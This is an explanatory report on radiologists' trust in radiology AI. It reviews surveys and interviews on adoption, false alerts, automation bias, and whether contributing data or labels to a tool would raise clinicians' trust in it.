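# Clinicians' trust in radiology AI and whether contributing data to the tools increases it

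## Radiology AI, trust, and the case for involving clinicians

Radiology AI is software that helps radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and other medical images, by analysing the images or taking over some of the routine work around them. Many radiologists doubt these tools. A common proposal is to have them supply cases, labels or corrections to a tool, on the theory that they would trust it and use it more if they saw it improve as a result. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by randomly assigning some radiologists to contribute data and others not to. The case therefore rests on indirect evidence, which is harder to interpret because writers on AI often mean different things by "trust".

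### What the tools do

Detection software marks suspicious spots, such as a possible tumour on a mammogram. Triage software screens new scans and moves the urgent ones up the queue. Other tools measure a nodule or compare it with last year's scan, and the newest ones draft the report. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced, in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that the US regulator had given its report-drafting software a status that is meant to speed up review but does not clear it for sale. El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide radiology work into nine stages, from ordering a scan to following up the patient, and find that research concentrates on the later ones, especially image analysis and reporting.

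A radiologist works through a worklist, the queue of exams awaiting a report, and opens each one in an image viewer. Triage tools reorder this queue before the radiologist sees any images. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes one hospital deployment in which reordering cut the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a clot in the lungs. Detection and measurement results appear during the read, as outlines over the image or a list of nodules beside it. The chest X-ray software in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* combined an AI-ordered worklist with a reporting screen that displayed a heat map of the suspicious area.

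Some radiology AI gives its output only after human readers have finished. In one breast-screening programme covered by the same 2026 review, the software flagged exams that two human readers had passed as normal, and an arbitrator reviewed them. This found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

### Why a good tool can look unreliable

Developers usually describe a tool's accuracy by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often the tool flags an exam when the disease is present, and specificity is how often it does not flag an exam when the disease is absent.

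If 5 of 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 4 or 5 of the cancers and 10% of the 995 healthy exams, which makes about 100 false alerts. A radiologist who checks every alert will find that only about 1 in 23 is a cancer, even though the developer can fairly say that the tool classifies 90% of exams correctly.

Those figures are not poor for the field. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports sensitivities from 55% to about 91% and specificities from 84% to 97% across types of mammography. There are many false alerts because cancer is rare among the women screened. If the same tool were used on a group in which 350 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, 315 of its 380 alerts would be correct.

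Cleared products show the same pattern. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from European imaging specialists, gives the example of a tool that detects unsuspected lung clots with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of flagged cases are false alarms. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that around 40–50% of alerts for brain bleeds are false among unselected emergency patients.

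Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), told Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false. A prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, also in the 2026 review, partly supports this. AI shortened the reading of exams it had not flagged from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, but did not shorten the reading of those it had flagged. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of users of a brain-bleed detector, 22 of 65 agreed that reviewing false alerts took more time than the tool was worth. Some of what looks like distrust of AI may be clinicians accurately describing what its alerts are like to work with.

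### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a tool when it might be wrong. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 18 radiologists in the Netherlands and Switzerland, uses a standard definition from psychology, an intention "to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations". The vulnerability is concrete for radiologists because they sign the report.

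Some philosophers object that "trust" is the wrong word. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* sets out Hatherley's argument that trust applies only to someone who can make and break commitments, so people can rely on an algorithm, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it. Ferrario and colleagues reply that trusting an algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. Their definition has a practical advantage, because a researcher could observe how much less a radiologist checks the algorithm.

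Reliance is whether a person follows, checks or ignores the output. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a web experiment in which dermatologists relied on AI very little. They switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of cases (139 of 1,384) where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 86% of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Acceptance is a willingness to adopt a tool and keep using it in routine work, and it depends on much besides trust. One radiologist interviewed by Chupetlovska and colleagues would probably not use a very accurate tool if loading, checking and reporting its results took eight minutes.

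The goal should be calibrated trust rather than higher trust, meaning trust that matches how often the tool is right, so that the radiologist follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Too much trust can lead to automation bias, which is following a wrong output because the tool produced it. Radiologists can also trust a tool too little and show algorithm aversion, preferring human judgement to an algorithm that does as well or better, often after seeing the algorithm err. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar describes the result in practice: "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

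An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests how much harm misplaced trust can do. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers simulated the product, so the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic. Experience may also protect readers better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers, false AI findings did not change the number of scans that very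 experienced readers called unremarkable.

Researchers seldom measure calibration, meaning whether people's trust in a tool matches its accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust. Of those, 41 asked people to rate their own trust or something close to it, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 measured calibration (some did more than one). So when a study reports that trust rose, it usually means that a questionnaire score rose. Strong and colleagues warn against taking such a rise as a sign of well-calibrated reliance, and their warning also applies to any rise that comes from contributing data.

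### What "involvement" can mean

Proposals to involve clinicians range from arrangements a radiologist may never hear about to ones in which radiologists help design the tools. In the most passive arrangement, the hospital removes patients' names from archived images and passes the images to a developer. The radiologists who reported those images have contributed in a sense, but have done no extra work. Six of the 18 people Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed raised data governance or ownership. Their comments included the view that hospitals supplying data should keep control of how developers use it.

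Annotation is the work of marking or labelling images so that a model can learn from them. *AI Deployment* (2024), a special report in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers can tolerate noise in training data provided it contains no bias, whereas test data must be very high quality. By that standard, a tired annotator who makes random mistakes does less damage to training data than a careful one who always draws the edge of a tumour too wide.

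In corrective feedback, the radiologist responds to the tool's output, for instance by deleting a false mark or redrawing an outline. If the model is fixed, the tool does not learn from the correction, which changes only that report. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a different process, physician-in-the-loop active learning, in which software selects the cases that are uncertain or most informative, radiologists label them, and developers retrain the model. The review recommends that such updates follow a plan fixed in advance and pass independent validation, so radiologists should not expect a correction to improve the tool by the next day.

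In local validation, a hospital tests the tool on its own patients and scanners without changing the model. This cannot improve the tool, but staff can learn from it what share of alerts is true in their own department. As the mammography example shows, they cannot work that out from the published sensitivity and specificity alone. A cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted this kind of proof that a tool "works safely in our patients and in our hospital".

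The most extensive form of involvement is a say in design, where clinicians help choose the problem and shape how the tool fits into reading a scan. *Multimodal Healthcare AI* (2024), a design study of radiology applications, repeats an older criticism that AI developers work "in a vacuum" and lists uncertainty about the tools' clinical value among the main obstacles to their use. Each form of involvement in this range gives clinicians more influence over the tool than the last, but does not necessarily take more effort, since annotating several thousand scans may well take longer than sitting on a design panel.

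### Who makes the proposal

Radiologists themselves support involving clinicians in AI development. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* calls co-design vital and cites a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members in which 98% agreed that radiology teams should take part in developing and validating AI tools. In the study by Chupetlovska and colleagues, 10 of the 18 radiologists said they were more likely to trust a tool if colleagues had helped to train, validate or test it. Their answer concerns colleagues' contributions, so it doesn't show whether they would trust a tool more if they contributed to it themselves.

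Companies also make this proposal. In *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis*, published in the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging on November 4, 2026, the radiologist Khan Siddiqui argued that radiology practices should move from passively using AI to actively creating it. Siddiqui (2026) starts from staff shortages and burnout, and complains that purchased products do not always suit a practice's patients or clinical preferences. Siddiqui's solution is the "imaging AI foundry", a platform that supplies a model already trained on millions of medical images. The practice then fine-tunes the model by retraining it on a smaller, selected set of its own cases.

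Siddiqui has a commercial interest in this advice. The author's note to an earlier article, Diagnostic Imaging's *The Inflection Point for AI in Radiology* (2026), names Siddiqui as founder, chief executive and chairman of HOPPR. The company sells AI Foundry, a platform for building and fine-tuning imaging models, and has offered it through Amazon's cloud marketplace since June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPR AI Foundry Now Available in AWS Marketplace* (2026). A practice that followed this advice would be a potential customer. The technical claim that local cases make a model fit local patients better can still be tested on its merits, but it is only the first step of the argument about trust.

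### The chain, and its rivals

The proposal is that contributing data improves the tool, users notice the improvement, their trust rises, and they use the tool more. Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold.

The tool may not improve if there are too few local cases or if the annotators disagree with one another. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* identifies such disagreement as a difficulty in learning from radiologists' feedback.

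If the mammography tool does improve, users may not notice. Suppose retraining raises its sensitivity from 90% to 95%. With 5 cancers in every 1,000 exams, it would catch one more cancer in every 4,000 exams, a difference no radiologist could notice from day to day. Users would probably see that gain only if someone showed them the figures. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% would halve the false alerts, from about 100 to about 50 per 1,000 exams. Radiologists would notice that change, though around eleven in twelve alerts would still be false.

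Some testimony supports the link between noticing that a tool has improved and trusting it. Participants in *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI*, a study that brought together people with different stakes in medical imaging, said that seeing models perform well could raise trust and persuade radiologists to adopt them. But seeing a tool improve may affect trust differently from seeing it perform well, because an improvement also shows that the earlier version was worse. Radiologists who trust a tool may still not use it. All 18 radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed named speed or time saved as a factor in whether they would use a tool, and a radiologist may also wait until the hospital has formally approved it.

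Contributing data might also raise trust even if the tool does not improve. A radiologist who has labelled training cases knows something about the data the model was trained on and where the model is likely to fail. The interviewees wanted this working knowledge, and one compared it to knowing enough MRI physics to recognise when something has gone wrong. Contributing may give a sense of control, which 15 of the 18 interviewees valued in the form of human oversight and the final say over a diagnosis. Or people may think better of a tool they helped to make. Understanding the tool could help radiologists calibrate their trust by telling good outputs from bad ones, but a feeling of control or ownership would raise trust in a poor tool as readily as in a good one.

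Contributing could instead lower trust, because correcting an error takes attention and makes the error easier to remember. Strong and colleagues note studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system err, even though its performance had stayed within the expected range. Some controlled experiments have also found that correcting a system lowers trust in it. Active learning could lower trust further. If the software sends radiologists the cases where its predictions are least certain, they will see its weakest performance and may assume it is typical.

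The predictions differ most clearly for a radiologist who keeps correcting a tool that never improves. The four-link chain gives no reason to expect a change in trust, because there is no improvement to notice. If trust depends on a sense of control, it should rise anyway, and if remembered errors matter more, it should fall.

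## Surveys of clinicians' attitudes to radiology AI

Surveys give the broadest picture of what clinicians think of radiology AI, but an imprecise one. Researchers usually write to the members of a professional society, and often fewer than one in ten reply. The answers show which complaints are common among people interested enough to respond, but are less reliable for estimating how many radiologists in a country use or distrust AI. Researchers rarely ask about contributing data, but in a Swedish survey that included the topic, almost two-thirds of respondents said that retraining a tool on radiologists' assessments would raise their trust in it.

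### How many clinicians use radiology AI

Azadeh Elmi of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues surveyed 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, a US professional body, and published the results in August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's trade report on the paper, *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, 47% had implemented AI to look for cancer, 11.2% planned to and 41.8% had not. The trade report gives no response rate.

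Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging*, describe a May 2024 survey of the same society, which 162 of 2,264 members (7.2%) answered. Of those, 90 (55.6%) used AI-based computer-aided detection. With samples this small, chance alone could account for the nine-point gap between the surveys, and different members may have replied, so the lower figure in the later paper does not mean that breast radiologists are giving up AI.

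Regular use looks less common in emergency radiology. *Radiologists' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology* (Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2025) reports 57 responses collected worldwide between October 2024 and August 2025. Almost all respondents (93%) were aware of AI tools, but only 28% used them frequently, and 23% used them daily in emergency imaging. The team took email addresses from recent papers in major radiology journals, so respondents probably publish more than most emergency radiologists do.

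The European Society of Radiology (ESR) has surveyed its members about AI several times. In 2018, 20.4% of respondents used AI in clinical practice. By early 2024, 47.9% did and another 25.3% planned to start, according to *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024). In both years the ESR asked, "Are you utilizing AI-based products or services in your clinical practice?" In a 2022 ESR survey, 276 of 690 respondents (40%) had practical experience with an AI algorithm, according to the society's summary, *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI*.

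Only 675 of 24,000 members (2.8%) replied to the 2018 survey, and 572 of 28,000 (2.0%) replied to the 2024 one. People who were neither radiologists nor trainee radiologists made up 1.3% of respondents in 2018 and 23.6% in 2024. Zanardo and colleagues suspect that those who replied were more interested in AI than the membership as a whole. If that was equally true in both years, the surveys' percentages are too high, but the rise between 2018 and 2024 is probably real.

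Radiologists' use of AI varies widely between countries. Nciki and Hlabangana (2025), in *Perceptions and attitudes towards AI among trainee and qualified radiologists*, surveyed 100 people at South African training hospitals, none of whom used AI in daily practice. Most knew of it from media reports. In an earlier survey of 3,666 trainees in China, *Radiology Residents' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, 72% said they had used "AI/machine learning/big data analysis" at work. That phrase is broad enough to include a lot of software that radiologists would not call AI tools.

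Physicians in general use AI mostly for tasks that don't involve images. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors in January and early February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% using AI in their work includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The share who picked at least one use from a list of 17 was 72%, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. Summarising research and standards of care was the most common use, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. A general physician's enthusiasm for AI may therefore come from software that writes up notes, and is weak evidence of how the same physician would regard an AI second opinion on a scan.

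### Expected and reported benefits

In Elmi's survey, radiologists who did not use AI expected more benefit from it than users reported. Among non-users, 59.3% expected AI to reduce recalls, in which a woman returns for further tests after a screening mammogram, while 34.7% of users reported a reduction. Fewer biopsies were expected by 36.4% of non-users and reported by 9.1% of users. Similarly, 56.0% of non-users expected less burnout, and 29.4% of users had noticed a reduction. The two groups had similar views of AI's effect on patient outcomes.

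Different people gave the two sets of answers, so the figures do not show that any individual radiologist was disappointed. Early buyers may have hoped for more than the non-users did, or for something different. But measured recall rates suggest that the users' answers are accurate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, pooled six studies that reported recall with and without AI. On average, recalls fell by 5% with AI, with an uncertainty range from a 19% fall to a 12% rise. They fell by 20% in a Danish programme and rose by 13% in a Spanish one.

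The meta-analysis attributes such differences to the threshold a programme sets for the tool and how it settles disagreements between readers, not to the algorithm. A radiologist whose recall rate has not changed may be using a good model. If so, retraining it on local cases would not necessarily help, but changing the threshold might.

Reports of benefits can also be based in good part on expectation rather than experience. In the survey by Nenow and colleagues, 71.0% named improved efficiency as a benefit of computer-aided detection, 65.2% named increased cancer detection and 39.1% named fewer recalls. Judging by the percentages, 138 people answered this question, but only 90 used the software, so at least 48 were giving an opinion about a tool they did not have.

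European users have been more likely to consider AI reliable than to see it reduce their workload. In the 2022 ESR survey, 75.7% of those who had used AI for diagnosis considered it generally reliable (140 of 185 people, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*). Only 42 had seen their workload fall significantly, while 129 had not. In 2024, 53% of the ESR respondents who had ever used an AI tool were satisfied or very satisfied with its performance, 34% were neutral and 12% were dissatisfied.

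*Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* (Wiedermann, Piccoliori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of what Italian patients, health professionals and the public think of AI in healthcare. Attitudes were consistently positive, but acceptance depended on physician oversight, training and clear regulation.

### How far clinicians trust it

Few of these researchers asked directly about trust. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) did so in *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, a survey of the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021. Of the society's 105 members, 47 replied (44.8%, far above the usual rate). Twenty-five of them (53.2%) said they would trust AI assessments of screening exams to a high or somewhat high degree. Of the other 22, 18 were uncertain and only four would trust the assessments to a low or somewhat low degree.

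The Swedish team did not define "trust", and respondents' comments suggest that a single rating leaves out a lot. One respondent would trust AI on easy cases but less when the breast tissue was harder to assess. Another said that trust depended entirely on the system, since only a few were good enough. Both described something close to calibrated trust, which a question about AI in general cannot measure.

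For *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, Goh, Ng and colleagues (2025) surveyed 17 people in Singapore between May 2023 and January 2024. Each had read at least 500 mammograms with AI. On average, they rated their confidence in AI as a companion reader, whose findings they would see alongside their own, at 5.4 out of 10. Twelve thought that AI performed worse than human radiologists, yet 11 recommended it as a companion. These views are compatible because a weaker reader can still catch something that a stronger one has missed. The sample was small and came from one department, and 13 of the 17 respondents were trainees.

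Doctors who send patients for scans depend on the radiologist's report and may never see the AI's output. *Implementation of AI in radiology* (Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues, 2025) surveyed German surgeons, internists and general practitioners, and analysed answers from 169 of the 453 invited (37%). They rated AI in radiological diagnosis 3.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive), and about 10% were negative. These ratings measure general goodwill towards AI, and a doctor who gave it a 4 could still expect the radiologist to check everything it does.

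Survey respondents are more likely to see misplaced trust in AI among their junior colleagues than in themselves. In the emergency radiology survey, they regarded less experienced colleagues as more trusting of AI, and some of the Swedish respondents commented that inexperienced radiologists were at greater risk of overconfidence. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues only partly supports this view, because wrong AI suggestions also misled very experienced readers.

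### What clinicians doubt

*An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021) is still useful for its list of obstacles. The team gathered answers from 54 mostly European countries between April and July 2019. They recruited through social media and through national societies, where response rates ranged from 2.2% in France to 13.7% in the Netherlands. Their companion paper, *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (2021), covers the obstacles respondents expected. The table compares its results with those of three later surveys. Each team offered its own list of answers, so only large differences between surveys are informative. A dash marks an obstacle for which the source gives no figure.

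| Obstacle to adoption | Huisman and colleagues, 2019 | Zanardo and colleagues, early 2024 | Nenow and colleagues, May 2024 | Elmi's survey in AuntMinnie, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 38% (of the software) | 49.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% |
| Legal issues | 62% (with ethical issues) | 43.7% | – | – |
| Weak evidence | 40% (results may not carry over to new settings) | 35.5% | – | – |
| Integration or IT | 35% | 24.0% | 62.0% | – |
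| Lack of trust | 37% | – | 63.3% | – |

In the 2019 survey, "lack of trust" meant a lack of trust among clinicians, staff or management, so a respondent who ticked it may have been describing colleagues' views. Similarly, 63.3% of respondents to the survey by Nenow and colleagues considered lack of trust a barrier to adoption, but the share who themselves distrust AI could be much smaller.

Complaints about false positives come closest to distrust in the strict sense, because they concern how often the tool is wrong. When asked where computer-aided detection gave the most false positives, 75.9% of the breast radiologists in that survey named scars from earlier surgery and 69.3% named benign calcifications (harmless specks of calcium). Many of them (61.7%) also thought the software was best at detecting calcifications. Radiologists who can say where a tool fails have some of the knowledge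 they need to calibrate their trust. They have also identified errors that developers might reduce by retraining on suitable cases, such as mammograms from women who have had surgery.

Weak evidence is also a reason to distrust a tool, though a reasonable person would drop that distrust once better evidence arrived. Radiologists surveyed by Goh and colleagues rated their confidence at 9.3 out of 10 for software tested on local data, 8.8 for software used in line with national screening guidelines and 5.8 for software backed by the vendor's internal analyses. They also disagreed far more about the vendors' analyses. Local validation alone might therefore provide some of the trust that people hope to gain from data contribution.

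Cost has little to do with trust, since a department may trust a tool it cannot afford. In the ESR's 2024 survey, 62% of respondents said their department had no dedicated AI budget. Similarly, poor integration mainly affects acceptance rather than trust. It may also be a greater worry before adoption than after, as only 17.8% of European users in 2022 reported technical difficulties in fitting AI into their workflow. False alerts affect both trust and acceptance because they make a tool less credible and slower to use. Ten of the 17 Singapore radiologists did not agree that AI reduced their workload, and attributed the extra work to deliberating over cases where they and the AI disagreed.

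Liability law affects the consequences of an error for the person who relies on a tool, but it doesn't make the error more likely. In the 2024 ESR survey, 44.6% expected radiologists alone to bear legal responsibility for AI output, 36.9% expected it to be shared and 11.9% expected it to fall on developers. These proportions had barely changed since 2018. When Gotta and colleagues asked referring doctors what most influenced their trust in AI, 25.0% chose clear responsibility for errors, 11.7% chose data protection and 56.3% chose transparency, meaning an explanation of how the system works and full disclosure of its training data. The reported choices did not include accuracy, so it is hard to tell whether these doctors would put transparency ahead of good results.

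Fear of losing skills can be a sign that clinicians find a tool dependable, because a tool can erode their skills only if they rely on it. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of doctors were concerned about skill loss, including those who were only "mildly" concerned. Concern was greater among doctors with less than ten years in practice.

In 2019 Huisman and colleagues asked, "Do you think the diagnostic radiologist's job is in danger due to AI?" Only 13% said yes. The published figure of 38% for fear of replacement also includes the 25% who said maybe, and most of that combined group expected their role to change without disappearing. Later results are mixed. Between 2018 and 2024 the share of ESR respondents who expected AI to create more radiology jobs fell from 32.3% to 20.1%, while the share expecting fewer rose from 23.3% to 28.3%, a change small enough to be chance.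 In May 2024, 27.5% of the breast radiologists felt that AI might threaten their job security, and 34.9% thought it could reduce their pay. Contributing cases to a tool would not ease these worries, and might well deepen them for a radiologist who sees the tool as a future competitor.

### Do people who know AI like it more?

Several surveys have found that clinicians who know more about AI approve of it more. *Artificial Intelligence Integration in Radiology in Saudi Arabia* (Alamoudi and Abdallah, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between radiology staff's knowledge of AI and their attitudes to it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Experience with AI may also improve attitudes. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* reports that, in the survey of Chinese trainees, those who had used AI were more likely to see it as useful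 and to support its adoption.

The most quoted result comes from the 2019 international survey, in which Huisman and colleagues classed 48% of respondents as having an "open and proactive attitude". People who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced had far higher odds of being in this group, with an odds ratio of 17.65 (1 would mean no difference) and a margin of uncertainty from about 6 to 51. This result is weaker than it looks because attitudes did not become steadily more positive with knowledge. Respondents who had only heard of AI were also more likely to be positive, while those with basic knowledge were less likely to be positive and more likely to fear for their jobs.

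The measure is also partly circular. To count as open and proactive, respondents had to answer yes to four questions: whether radiologists should lead the development of AI, whether they would use it in the clinic, whether they planned to learn about it and whether they would like to work with computer scientists on an algorithm. The group with "advanced" knowledge included 57 people already engaged in AI research or development, a third of the total. These people were likely to say yes to working on an algorithm because they already did similar work. Willingness to use AI in the clinic, which is closer to acceptance, was also associated with advanced knowledge, but with a much smaller odds ratio of 5.38.

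When Högberg and colleagues asked radiologists about trust in AI assessments instead, they found no significant correlation with either self-rated AI literacy (−0.11) or experience of using AI (−0.05). With 47 respondents, they could have missed a modest correlation, but probably not one as strong as the Saudi figure, because the upper end of the confidence interval for literacy was 0.19. Knowing about AI may make people view the technology more favourably without making them more willing to rely on its reading of a mammogram.

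Clinicians who use AI are not always more enthusiastic about it than non-users. In the 2024 ESR survey, 25.2% of AI users expected the technology to reduce radiology jobs, compared with 31.2% of non-users, but the difference between the groups' answers fell just short of statistical significance. In Elmi's survey, users reported fewer benefits than non-users expected. Familiarity may well make clinicians less afraid of AI while also lowering their hopes for it.

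### Contributing data, and the problem of cause

The Swedish survey comes closest to testing the proposal. Högberg and colleagues asked respondents how much their trust would increase if the system were retrained on breast radiologists' assessments. Thirty of the 47 (63.8%) said it would increase to a high or somewhat high degree, and 13 were uncertain. This result is encouraging for the proposal and fits what radiologists told Chupetlovska and colleagues in interviews about tools their colleagues had helped build.

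The question's wording slightly favored the idea that contributing data increases trust. The choices ranged from a low to a high degree of increase, so a radiologist who expected retraining to lower trust could say so only in a comment. The assessments it referred to were not necessarily the respondent's own. It also did not separate the act of contributing from any improvement that followed, so a positive answer is compatible with every explanation of why contributing might help.

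The survey also asked people to predict their own reactions to something they had probably never used. Twenty-two of the respondents had no experience of AI at work, and Högberg and colleagues note that systems that keep learning in the clinic are still rare, presumably because they fit badly with rules on certification and data sharing. What non-users expect of AI differs from what users report, which is a reason to discount such predictions.

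Just telling clinicians about the retraining might have much of the same effect. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said information about the system's continuing learning would help them judge how far to trust it, and 76.6% said the same of information about the training data. Only 36.2% wanted to know about the underlying code. Some respondents thought radiologists do not need to look into any of this once a regulator has approved the system.

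Clinicians strongly want to be involved in AI, but mostly by having a say in it. The American Medical Association found that 85% of doctors want to be consulted about or responsible for adopting AI in their practice. In the ESR survey, the 98% who saw a role for radiology teams in developing AI were all those who chose any answer other than "none". Of all respondents, 62.1% chose supervising every stage of development, 44.8% chose helping to define the task, and only 31.6% chose providing labelled images, hardly more than in 2018.

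In practice, however, the most common task among the 286 ESR respondents involved in AI research was annotating images or providing annotated ones (47.2%). A programme that asked radiologists for labels but gave them no part in decisions would offer the form of involvement that relatively few of them choose.

Even if a survey found more approval of AI among radiologists who had contributed data, it could not show that contributing caused the approval, because people who already like AI are more likely to volunteer. For example, if 40 of 100 radiologists approve of AI, half of those 40 might sign up to label cases, along with one in six of the other 60. If labelling changed nobody's mind, a later survey would still find that 20 of the 30 labellers approve of AI (67%), compared with 20 of the 70 who did no labelling (29%).

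Working conditions could create the same pattern. In the 2019 survey, advanced AI knowledge was more common in academic hospitals and among people with a research background. An academic radiologist may have both more chances to work on AI and better tools, and may approve of AI because of the tools. Huisman and colleagues adjusted for age, workplace and several other factors, but they did not measure the quality of each hospital's software, so they could not adjust for it.

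Low response rates are another problem. Zanardo and colleagues point out that people with strong views in either direction are more likely to answer a voluntary survey. Clinicians who have worked on AI may reply because the subject interests them, while others may reply mainly when they have a grievance. Involvement and approval would then be correlated among respondents even if they were unrelated in the profession as a whole.

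The closest thing to a real comparison, also in the 2024 ESR data, has the same problems. Of the 215 respondents who did research on AI, 24.2% expected it to reduce radiology jobs, compared with 30.8% of the 357 who did not. Zanardo and colleagues suggest that direct experience of using or researching AI may reduce the fear of job losses. But chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups, and people who feared for their jobs may have avoided AI research. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, an Austrian study published in June 2026, aims to compare physicians with and without AI experience, but it too relies on a single round of questions. Surveying the same radiologists before and after they contribute data would at least show whether the attitude or the contribution came first, though not how they would have felt if they had contributed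 nothing.

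## Interviews on what makes radiologists trust a tool

In the Swedish survey, almost two-thirds of respondents expected to trust a system more if developers retrained it on breast radiologists' assessments, but their ratings don't explain why. In interviews, radiologists have talked mostly about tools that colleagues helped to train or test, and seldom about contributing their own cases. The reasons they give for trusting a tool suggest that much of the benefit of involving clinicians could come from a few respected people checking it and telling everyone else what they found.

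### Eighteen radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich

Chupetlovska and colleagues give the most detailed account. They approached 23 radiologists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute in Amsterdam and the City Hospital of Zurich, and interviewed the 18 who agreed, typically for about half an hour. All 18 had used AI in the clinic or in research, for tasks such as measuring lung nodules and finding clots in the lungs. Seven had also helped train, test or develop algorithms that detect tumours or measure their volume.

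The interviewers asked everyone the same questions and let them raise other topics. The team then counted how many people explicitly mentioned each theme.

| Theme | Mentioned by (of 18) | What the radiologists wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 18 | Results that are ready when they open the exam and quick to check |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 | Few errors, and steady performance across scanners and types of case |
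| Institution behind the tool | 16 | A university, hospital or non-commercial body rather than a company |
| Published evidence | 11 | Large trials and papers in reputable journals |
| Clinician involvement | 10 | Colleagues who had helped to train, validate or locally test the tool |
| Colleagues' opinions | 10 | Good experiences reported by peers they knew or respected |
| Patients in the training data | 9 | To know which population the tool had learned from |
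| Data governance or ownership | 6 | Hospitals that keep control of the data they supply |

These counts show how many radiologists mentioned each factor, which may differ from how many care about it. For example, some who never mentioned published evidence may still want it. The interview guide included clinician involvement as a topic, so the ten who valued it may not have raised it unprompted. All 18 participants were volunteers from two university hospitals and already familiar with AI, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each view is among radiologists elsewhere.

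Most of the interviewees ranked accuracy first. Chupetlovska and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier reviews, including *Factors influencing AI acceptance in radiology*, by Verwey and colleagues (2025), which covers the whole radiology workflow. A later systematic review, *AI Adoption, Adaptation, and Workforce Sustainability in Medical Imaging* (2026), puts more weight on usefulness. Of its 69 articles, 41 identified perceived benefits as a key reason for adopting AI, while 28 centred on trust.

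For the 18 interviewees, time mainly affected whether they would use a tool. Three would give up some time if patients benefited, but two would not use even a very accurate tool if it slowed them down significantly. Three also said they could accept some false positives, as long as these were quick to check and the tool could catch something a person might miss, such as a clot in the lungs.

The preference for non-commercial institutions makes it harder to tell whether contributing data increases trust. The interviewees trusted a tool more if reputable hospitals had adopted it, a major radiological society had endorsed it or it held European certification. Two said that a good reputation might persuade them to try a tool, but that whether they kept it would depend on its accuracy. One of them thought that "even small companies with a good product can earn trust through performance". If radiologists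 at a university hospital label cases for a tool that the hospital builds itself, and later say they trust it, the hospital's reputation may explain as much of that trust as the labelling does.

### What "clinician involvement" meant

According to the abstract, 10 of the 18 radiologists valued clinician involvement "in system design". In the results, however, this involvement refers to colleagues' work on training, validation or local testing. The radiologists had in mind experts in the field, researchers from reputable institutions or local clinicians, and argued that such people make sure a tool is clinically relevant.

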